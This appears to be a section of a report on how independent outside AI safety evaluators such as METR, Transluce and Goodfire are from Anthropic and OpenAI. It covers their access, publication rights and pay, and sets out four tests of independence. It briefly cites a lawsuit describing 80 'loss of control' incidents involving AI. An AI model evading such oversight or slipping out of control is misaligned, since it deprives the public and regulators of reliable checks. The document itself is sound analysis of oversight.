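| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
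| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

As written, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's arrangements don't match what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". The researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

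The other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and correct problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company whose client might want to buy it is poorly placed to judge that client independently. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI chose four credible partners without being forced to.

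### Has outside review been independent in practice?

METR's reports of November 2026 offer some evidence. They came from a project that Anthropic and METR had started before the September promise, according to ETV Bharat, but METR already had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the project and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access for the work (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

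METR then disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed an early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that depended heavily on Anthropic's goodwill would have had a reason to leave out the disagreement.

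A bigger problem is that Anthropic removed evidence from METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, as mentioned earlier. METR was at least free to disclose the removals in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and to list the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers can see how much they must take on trust.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it, and has close social ties to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

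METR's public disagreement shows that these ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic, so Gyges goes too far in dismissing its independence. But the disagreement was fairly mild, and METR's staff may find it harder to publish a finding that would block a major release by their friends. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

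### Four tests of independence

A research unit depends more on the lab it studies or works for when the lab controls its computing power, publications and pay, and when the unit cannot stop a release. A lab that controls the unit's computing power can decide which experiments it runs. If the unit has no right to publish, outsiders may never learn of a bad result. Staff are reluctant to anger whoever funds their salaries, and shares in the company give them a direct interest in its success. If the unit cannot stop a release, managers can ignore a warning they disagree with.

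| Question | Superalignment team at OpenAI | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls its compute? | OpenAI, which reportedly never provided what it promised | Mostly Anthropic, which provides hardware and system access |
| Who can block publication? | OpenAI, as the employer | Anthropic can remove details but can't veto findings on risk |
| Who pays its staff? | OpenAI, partly in shares | METR, which has raised its own funding |
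| Can it stop a release? | No | No |

The Superalignment team depended on OpenAI in every respect. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. METR is much more independent of AI companies on pay and somewhat more independent on publication, but it still can't run a large experiment on Anthropic's models without Anthropic's help.

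A unit that fails the tests can still do good research. The Superalignment team's experiments were good science, and the team could run them partly because it worked inside OpenAI. A unit whose job is to invent safety methods can be less independent than one that has to tell the public whether a model is safe. For a reviewer, the right to publish is probably the most important of the four, because a lab that ignores a public warning has to explain itself to customers, investors and governments.

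An evaluator can also take its findings to a body that can stop a release. Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a valuable safeguard because OpenAI's managers can't keep the findings from the committee. But to stop a release, the committee would have to act against the wishes of the company's leaders and investors, and when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they couldn't keep him out.

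Governments don't need a lab's permission to investigate. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A court can order a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator would have to ask for. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a court would need experts to interpret the evidence. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let a regulator delay a release on their advice, making them much more like the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison.
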